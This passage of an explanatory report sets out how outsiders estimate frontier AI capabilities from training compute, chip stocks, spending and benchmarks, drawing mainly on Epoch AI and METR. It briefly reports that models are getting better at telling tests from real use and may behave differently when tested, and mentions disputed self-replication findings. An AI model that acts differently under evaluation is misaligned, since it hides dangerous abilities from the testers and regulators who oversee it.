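# Inferring the state of frontier AI from outside: compute, benchmark and task-horizon estimates

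## What outsiders want to know and what they can see

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build such models, and they know far more than anyone else about how capable their best models are. Governments, researchers and the public mostly have to infer those capabilities. Researchers in a small field devoted to this problem estimate the computing power behind a model from chips and spending, combine test scores into general scales of capability, and work out how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can finish alone. Many of the most widely cited figures come from two nonprofits, Epoch AI and METR.

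Developers train a model by running a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training run in Epoch AI's public overview, which produced xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

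A released model is one that its developer offers to the public. An unreleased model is one that the developer has trained, and may already use internally, but has not offered to the public. Some developers give a model only to a few chosen organisations, which for most outsiders is the same as not releasing it.

### Who needs the answer

Regulators need compute estimates because some of them have written compute thresholds into law. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Bello points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (2026) that this threshold is a proxy based on computing power and doesn't test what a model can do. Grok 4's training compute is already about fifty times the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed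 compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of around 30 notable models above a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP, by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its 2030 figure is 61 in a slow scenario and 528 in a fast one. A regulator with a fixed threshold must either handle the growing number of models above it or keep raising it, and needs to know how quickly compute is growing to do either sensibly.

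Governments could require companies to report. The United States ordered developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, but revoked the order in 2025.

States without frontier laboratories are worse placed, and even a close ally of the United States can lose its view at short notice. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The US dropped the request less than three weeks later, if the Telegraph story relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026)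 is correct. Britain's access still depended on the goodwill of private companies and another government, and most countries have no such institute.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a joint statement in which leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks, and trusted evaluation that countries in every region can draw on. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. By late October, 29 countries had signed. The signatories also want UN members to consider a body that would convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Bello objects that states cannot act together on a threshold that they have not defined together and do not know a model has crossed, and this objection seems hard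 to answer.

Other outsiders are scientists who assess catastrophic risk and prefer not to rely on developers' claims. Their largest collective effort is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has about ninety authors. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the difficulties the report covers include that developers often keep key information proprietary and that tests before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in the world.

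A case Bello recounts illustrates the problem with relying on developers' own thresholds. Anthropic originally set its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at a model that could "significantly help" certain groups create and deploy them. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that its new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but maintained that the model fell short of the risk the threshold was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but anyone who wants to check needs evidence that does not come from Anthropic.

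### From money to risk

The reasoning that outsiders use forms a chain:

money and chips → training compute → measured capability → risk

Every arrow is an inference, and each can fail in its own way.

The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the speed they actually reach, times how long they run. But only some of a company's chips train its next flagship model. Others run small experiments, and a great many do inference for paying customers. An analyst who knew exactly how many chips a company controls would still not know what share of them went into one training run, or for how many weeks. Companies rarely disclose either figure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual scoring of how open developers are, reports an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and lists training compute among the subjects on which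 companies were most opaque.

Models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks, which is why Epoch AI calls compute a useful proxy for capability. But the connection is loose, because two companies can use the same amount of compute and end up with different models if one has better data or algorithms. Further training of a finished model also makes compute harder to relate to capability. Epoch's count of models above a compute threshold treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, since the developer made R1 by training V3 further, but Epoch concedes that some variants of this kind could be significant in their own right.

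Testing a model directly avoids relying on the proxy, but the results are still uncertain. A test shows only what testers manage to elicit from the model, so OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound". Bello, citing the International AI Safety Report, notes that models have also become better at telling tests from ordinary use, so a model might behave differently during a test and testers could miss a dangerous ability.

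The last step, inferring risk from a measured capability, is probably the weakest. When OpenAI published its biological-risk tests for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, an independent analyst looked at the multiple-choice questions and said, "I can't tell if o1-preview meets OpenAI's definition of 'high risk.'" The analyst, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The scores were sound, but they didn't establish whether the model was high risk. Testers can even disagree about the same systems. In 2024 researchers at China's Fudan University found that models from Meta and Alibaba had passed a "red line" for self-replication, but Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

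Outsiders know much more about released models than unreleased ones, because anyone who can pay for access to a released model can run a benchmark on it without first estimating chips or compute. For an unreleased model, they have to rely on those estimates and whatever the company chooses to disclose.

### In view and out of view

Outsiders can see a surprising amount. They can test released models and read the benchmark scores that developers publish, along with system cards, which describe how developers tested a model and what they found. They can also read companies' filings with securities regulators. Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. It estimates that the largest known one, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, $35 billion in capital costs and computing power equal to roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch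 also uses chip sales to estimate that five big technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Outsiders do not see what data and algorithms a developer uses in training, the order in which it applies them, or how it divides its chips between training, experiments and customers. Compute data is incomplete even for well-known models. Epoch AI had training compute values for 44 of the 70 or so notable base models of 2023.

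Outsiders also can't see unreleased models, except by accident or invitation. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Epoch's 2025 projections assumed that the largest models at any given time will probably be publicly known, though with some delay. Even if that is true, hidden models can be more capable than public ones at any particular moment, and this gap matters most if companies are using the hidden models to speed up their own research. Outside oversight of that use is limited, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 conference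 paper, aimed to address a perceived lack of guidance on which facts companies should publish about it.

Outsiders can occasionally learn about a model from its published work, even when they cannot use the model itself. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. Mathematicians could learn something about the model by reading the proofs, but not quickly, because OpenAI had released roughly half the results unconfirmed.

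### Epoch AI and METR

Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* traces the organisation to a group of volunteers who began collecting data on AI models in 2021 and founded the nonprofit after a 2022 paper on trends in training compute did well. It now works along most of the chain and is strongest at the beginning. Its public databases cover more than 3,200 machine-learning systems since 1950, as well as chips, data centres and company finances, and include estimates of how much compute each of five leading developers uses. To measure capabilities, it runs and collects benchmarks and combines them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

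METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") studies AI agents, models that act on a computer over many steps, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and took its present name as a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It is best known for the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It also evaluates models before release, reviews companies' own risk reports and investigates incidents.

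Epoch and METR differ most in how much access they have to AI companies. Epoch works largely from public evidence, though it has run evaluations for developers. Companies sometimes give METR inside access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, and shared non-public information about capabilities and the pace of progress. Later in 2026, Anthropic also gave METR access to internal data on its research. The participants in the risk report approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Under the confidentiality rules described in METR (2026), only the METR researchers directly involved with a non-public model know about it, and they refer to it by codename. METR may therefore know a good deal that its public figures do not reflect.

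METR and Epoch AI also handle money differently, which affects how far a sceptic should trust them. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, although they give it a significant amount of free model access. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists paid and collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, as well as grants, the largest of which was $22.7 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch also keeps part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks. Its stated safeguards are disclosure and editorial control over what it publishes, and it makes no policy recommendations. Epoch and METR worked together on a software engineering benchmark in 2025, so agreement between them is still evidence, but somewhat weaker than agreement between two groups with no contact.

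### What it would mean for an estimate to be accurate

People who ask whether these organisations get it right can have quite different things in mind.

Outsiders may want to check a single number, such as whether training Grok 4 really took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP or whether Mythos Preview can really finish tasks that would take an expert about 17 hours. METR made the 17-hour estimate in May 2026 for an early version of the model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. A developer can settle a question about compute by disclosing the figure, but it has no true time horizon on file to disclose, so the best check on that estimate is a new measurement with more and harder tasks.

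Or they may be asking about the trend, which can be right even when every number is wrong. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from four to six. If all of its estimates were twice too high, the growth rate would still be right, because the error cancels in the ratio of one year's figure to the last. A constant delay in releasing models also preserves the trend. If companies always held back their best models for six weeks, the public curve would run six weeks late but have the same slope. METR's *Why donate?* says the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that pace, the best public model would complete tasks about 13% shorter than the best model in existence could. But if the delay lengthens from year to year, the public curve will climb too slowly,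 even if every published number is correct for its own model.

Outsiders may also be asking whether the measure has much to do with useful or dangerous ability at all. A model that finishes a 17-hour software task under test conditions might be of little help in a real company with an old code base and vague instructions. It might also be more dangerous than its score suggests, if the tasks leave out the skills an attacker would want. More precise scoring can't resolve this. That takes evidence from outside the test, such as studies of people at work or investigations of real incidents, which is much scarcer than benchmark data. METR itself treated the question as open in late 2025, when its *Progress Report* (2025) listed a better understanding of how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities among its research aims.

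## Estimating the compute used to train one model

A training compute figure, such as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, usually comes from a short calculation. If a developer publishes a model's training compute, Epoch AI copies the number into its database. Otherwise, Epoch estimates it in one of three ways: counting the arithmetic operations needed to train a model of that size, multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, or working backwards from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch prefers to count operations, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about what fraction of their peak speed the chips reached. It uses benchmark scores when a company has disclosed very little, as is usual for the most advanced models.

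### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most language models the rule is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token, two in the forward pass and about four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. In the backward pass, it works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic because at each layer the computer calculates both the corrections to that layer's parameters and the error signal for the layer before it. If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens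 count twice.

Many chips do the multiplication and the addition in a single step. Epoch still counts two operations, since manufacturers quote chip speeds that way. Some papers count one, so an analyst who missed the difference would be off by a factor of two.

In a sparse model such as a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The rule therefore counts only the parameters active for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, using the total would make the estimate fifteen times too high. Researchers outside Epoch follow the same convention. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule to a dozen small open models and gets 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Qwen3-8B from 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens.

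The rule can overestimate or underestimate training compute. For the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, it gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives about 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The rule's estimate is higher because many of the model's 213 million parameters are in tables that convert words into numbers, and looking up a table entry takes no arithmetic. These tables matter much less in very large models. With long texts, the rule underestimates compute because it leaves out the arithmetic for comparing each token with others in the same sequence, an operation called attention.

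### Counting the chips

The hardware method needs no information about the model itself:

training compute ≈ chips × running time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50%. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI wrote that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work one V100 chip does in 2,500 days. At the V100's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

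Peak speed depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format BF16 and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8, so a wrong guess about the format doubles or halves the estimate. The error can be larger with older chips. MedBERT's developers trained it for one week on one V100 but did not report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and Epoch estimates that the missing information alone could change the result fourfold.

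Epoch doesn't adjust for number format even when it is known, so an 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation each count as one. This keeps the counting simple, but two training runs with equal totals may not have done equally useful work.

### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, for an outsider to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. All the parameters are active for every token, so the count is

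6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵, presumably from the same sum.

For the hardware side, the model card Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole model family, gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. If the chips had run at full BF16 speed throughout, they would have performed

30.84 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second ≈ 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP

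The two methods agree if utilization was 34.5%. Meta reports 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of training, with 41% for the main configuration of 16,384 chips. An analyst who assumed 41% utilization for all the chip-hours would get 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 19% too high.

Downtime and attention explain nearly all of the gap. In one 54-day period Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to faulty hardware. Useful training still took up a little over 90% of the elapsed time, but Meta's utilization figures describe the chips' speed only while training is running, and the chip-hours presumably include the downtime. The simple rule also leaves out the operations used for attention. It gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶ operations for one pass over a training sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 8% less than the 2.17 × 10¹⁶ in NVIDIA's benchmarking guide. With NVIDIA's figure the total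 rises to 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the implied utilization to 37.6%, almost exactly what 41% utilization for 92% of the time would produce.

Someone who knew only the chip-hours and the chip type, and assumed 30 to 50% utilization, would have estimated that the run used between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Errors of that size matter little when the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year.

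### Working back from test scores

When a developer discloses neither the model's size and data nor its chip-hours, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark results. Scores on most benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, as compute grows. Small models do little better than guessing, then scores climb quickly, then they flatten out near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same shape in its model of capability. In its simplest form, with x as the logarithm of training compute,

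score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

where b is the level of x at which a model scores 50% and a sets the steepness. Epoch fits one such curve per benchmark, using models whose compute it already knows. It then turns the equation round to find the compute that would explain the unknown model's score:

x = b + (1/a) × ln(score / (1 − score))

Epoch repeats this for every benchmark on which the model has a score and takes the median. The method works best in the middle of the curve. Near the top, raising the score from 97% to 98% shifts the inferred x about ten times as far as raising it from 50% to 51%, so a benchmark on which models score close to 100% is almost useless for estimating compute.

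Such curves can work very well when a developer predicts its own model's performance. Meta trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and used them to predict how its 405B model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The prediction was only slightly low, even though the 405B model used nearly 4,000 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. But Meta was predicting a score from a known amount of compute, using its own data and recipe, whereas outsiders have to estimate compute from the score of a model trained with somebody else's recipe.

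Training methods also improve, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. If the models used to fit the curve are a year older than the unknown model, the method could overstate its compute by a factor of around six. To limit this error, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because Google released it later than the other models whose compute Epoch was estimating with this method.

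Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the known training compute of some models and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two thirds of the true value. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. When Epoch hid the whole Llama 3 family at once, the estimate for the 70B model was about three times too high and the estimate for the smallest model was half the true value.

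An average error of 2.2 is better than one might expect, but the test could only use models with disclosed compute, which are mostly open models. Epoch most needs the method for the companies that publish least, and they may train their models differently from those in the test.

Plotting benchmark scores against compute estimates derived from those scores is also circular, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two. Epoch AI marks these estimates in its database and tells users to exclude them from such analyses. In an early 2025 comparison of Chinese and other models, it imputed compute for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but left those values out of its main dataset because it considered them too speculative. Including them did not noticeably change the growth trends.

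### Three grades of confidence

Epoch labels each record by how uncertain its figures are. With 90% confidence, a "Confident" value is within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31 (1.5 orders of magnitude). One label covers compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain. A model with a fairly good compute estimate can therefore still get a low-confidence label because its dataset size is unknown.

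Llama 3.1 405B easily qualifies as "Confident". So does a model for which Epoch knows everything except utilization, because the usual range of 30 to 50% can't produce an error close to threefold. The documentation gives MedBERT, whose number format is unknown, as its example of a record rated only "Likely".

GPT-4 is Epoch's example of a "Speculative" estimate. OpenAI published neither the model's size nor its training data, so Epoch multiplied out figures from secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the run to get 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation is the same as the one for Llama, and the result may well be close. But an error in either report would carry through to the estimate, and no outsider can check the reports against an official document.

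Epoch's three grades are best read as a warning about the type of evidence, and only loosely as error bars. Taken literally, GPT-4's label would allow anything from 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model could have needed no more compute than Meta's small 8B model, or more than Grok 4. Epoch clearly doesn't believe that, because its separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes GPT-4 under a milder label, "low-precision".

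### Estimates for recent models

The most useful single view of Epoch's estimates is that separate list, which it compiled in mid-2025 and which contains 33 models. These are some of the entries:

| Model | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Secondhand reports on chips and duration |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
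| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and company statements |
| o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | – |

Eight of the 33 models, all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute estimate: GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. Epoch included them because they performed well and their developers had plenty of chips. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together account for 19 entries, none of which has Epoch's "high-precision" label. Estimates of training duration are also scarce. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* covers 42 frontier language models released since 2020, but has estimates of both compute and training time for only 19.

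Errors in one estimate also carry over into estimates based on it. Epoch had inferred the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from scores. It estimated Claude Opus 4 at 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by starting from that figure and assuming that Anthropic had scaled up.

GPT-4.5 is the most instructive entry because there is enough evidence to estimate its compute a second way. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used satellite images and other evidence to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With BF16 speed and 30% utilization, the hardware formula gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the lowest of those figures. The highest figures, with 50% utilization, give 7 × 10²⁶. Values in the middle give about 2.6 × 10²⁶, four times the estimate in the table.

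The hardware figure is probably more accurate. Epoch wrote that it had better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its total FLOP. Epoch also expected GPT-4.5 to have cost somewhat less than Grok 4, which it put at around $500 million, whereas 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have cost only about $90 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization.

The estimate is probably low because GPT-4.5 was a weak model for its size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You speculates that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as a disaster. Inferring size from performance underestimates large models that perform poorly. This matters to anyone counting how many models exceed a legal threshold. Epoch AI names Grok-3 as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, but based on the hardware figures,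 GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was very likely above it too.

Epoch AI published no total for GPT-5's training compute, but its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely took less than its predecessor. This would be the first such decrease in the GPT series, in which each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before.

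In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, one would by then have used about six times as much compute. Either growth had slowed, or there had been larger runs that Epoch lacked the evidence to estimate, and its public figures aren't enough to tell which.

### What developers have confirmed

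None of the 33 entries on the list is a case where a developer published a full compute figure that Epoch had earlier needed to estimate, and the existing checks are only partial.

Anthropic has commented publicly on the training cost of two models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Epoch estimates that the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $50 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization. This is consistent with Amodei's remark, but so is an estimate half as large. Anthropic's comments about Claude 3.7 Sonnet were similar, and Epoch used them to derive a ninefold range, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A figure as vague as "a few tens of millions of dollars" doesn't allow a much narrower estimate.

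An announcement by the start-up Inflection allows an indirect check of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Inflection said it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's estimate. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch assumed that the better model had used at least as much, so it raised its figure for Inflection-2.5 to 1.0 × 10²⁵. If that was 40% of GPT-4's compute, GPT-4 would have used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch's estimate. That is good agreement for a "Speculative" record if Inflection knew how much compute OpenAI had used, but it may have been relying on hearsay too.

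Epoch AI estimated that an average GPT-4o query uses less energy than a lightbulb does in five minutes, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later corroborated the figure. This is a clearer confirmation, and it is encouraging about Epoch's general approach, but it doesn't test Epoch's estimates of training compute.

### What the totals leave out

All three methods were developed when pretraining used nearly all the compute. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then do post-training to make the model follow instructions and solve problems. Until recently, according to Epoch, most language models used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, so an estimate that ignored post-training was only about 1% too low.

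This changed around September 2024 with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes successful approaches more likely. Generating each token of an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes several more. An outsider applying the counting rule would need to know how many tokens the model generated and how many of those it learned from, and developers seldom publish either number. Llama 3.1 didn't use this kind of training, but its developers did generate 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and keep the best, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion leaves out the compute for that.

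In its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch assumed that the reasoning training for early reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models. The share has probably risen since. Epoch cites an estimate that developers are scaling up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months.

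The hardware method can in principle include reinforcement learning, since it counts chip use regardless of the task, but reports of a training run's length tend to describe pretraining. Benchmark scores don't help either. Reasoning models score higher partly because they use more compute when answering, which breaks the relationship between scores and training compute, so Epoch does not apply the benchmark method to them.

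A developer can have a large model write synthetic training data for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate the larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Epoch leaves open whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. The counting rule gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta used the 405B model to improve its smaller models during post-training, and training the 405B model took about 50 times as much compute. Amodei evidently thought this mattered, since he added that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training had not involved a larger or more expensive model.

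Epoch's totals also exclude experiments. They cover only the final training run, and a company may use much more compute on the experiments it runs to plan it. Epoch thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

### How well compute still predicts capability

Among models of roughly the same age, those trained with more compute tend to score higher. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain finds that most models below 10²⁴ FLOP barely beat random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Above that level, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, the gain is about 17 points, with much more scatter. More recent models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4, do better than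 older ones trained with similar compute.

A model's age now matters nearly as much to its capability as its compute. If developers need a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability, a year of progress is worth about as much as making the training run six times larger, or roughly 9 points on GPQA Diamond at Denain's rate. Without knowing when the developer trained a model, an outsider can infer much less about its capability from a compute estimate than the estimate's precision suggests.

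A company's more capable model can use less training compute than its predecessor. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at coding, search and many other useful tasks, although OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute. Epoch attributes this to new post-training methods that let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustrative example, spending $2 million on the new kind of post-training and $20 million on pretraining could match spending $2 million on the old kind and $200 million on pretraining. Epoch stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and varies by benchmark.

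The weakening may be temporary. Scaling up post-training improved models with little extra compute because it started out so small. Tripling 1% of the compute budget adds only 2% to the total. Once post-training takes up half the budget, tripling it doubles the total, and a company that wants a better model needs a larger run again. Epoch expected this to happen within about a year of September 2025. The argument is sound, but it assumes that nobody finds another way to improve models with little extra compute in the meantime.

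Recent trends in training compute are a poor guide to trends in capability. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was among the top ten by training compute when it was released, so the fivefold annual growth describes the largest runs, which did not always produce the best models. At that rate, compute would have grown more than fiftyfold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But Epoch found that most of the best models available during that period had used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4.

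## Estimating a company's compute from spending, chips, buildings and leaks

A company can hide the size of a training run much more easily than it can hide its computers. Suppliers make the chips, construct the buildings, provide the electricity and bill for their work, and many of them report to shareholders or regulators. Outsiders therefore often know more about a developer's total computing power than about any one of its recent models.

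Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), estimates that stock for five developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power figures OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, times a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Power figure in a leaked OpenAI memo |
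| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, times a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Satellite images and company filings |

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for adding up different chips. Epoch divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as 0.66 H100e and Nvidia's newer GB200 as about 2.5.

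The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model is serving customers. Epoch has since built a separate index for that use. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The estimates also count chips available to a developer, whether or not they are in use.

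### Dividing the bill by the price

The simplest method starts from what a company pays to rent chips:

chips in use ≈ yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch used this method to estimate Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch fitted a growth curve to these annual totals to estimate the spending rate at that point, which was about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, that pays for 209,000 H100e, with a 90% range from 145,000 to 298,000.

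Both steps introduce error. Depending on the shape of the curve, the spending rate could have been anywhere from $2.5 billion to $5 billion. The price is usually the bigger source of error, because list prices change quickly and large customers negotiate unpublished discounts. A one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 during 2024.

For OpenAI, Epoch could compare this method with an estimate based on electrical power. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The two estimates for the end of 2025 are close, at 1.64 million H100e from spending and 1.74 million from power. Those for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 and 384,000, so the agreement a year later may be partly luck. Epoch trusts the power figures more because OpenAI published them itself and they need fewer assumptions.

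Capital spending by the big cloud companies is a much worse input. It will reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), but some of that pays for leases and power contracts for future capacity, which can't be used for training yet.

The newest spending figures are for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch). That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

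Anthropic's spending probably grew much faster than its supply of chips that quarter, though, because about $5 billion went on short-term compute, which cost markedly more than similar capacity under multi-year contracts. Its filing puts total compute and infrastructure spending at $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to a Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*.

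### From $9.9 billion to FLOP

Anthropic doesn't publish either price, but there is some evidence for both. In August 2025 a survey by the research firm SemiAnalysis found that three-year rentals cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour. The best evidence for short-term prices is Google's agreement to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch counts these as about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour, about three times the older contract rate.

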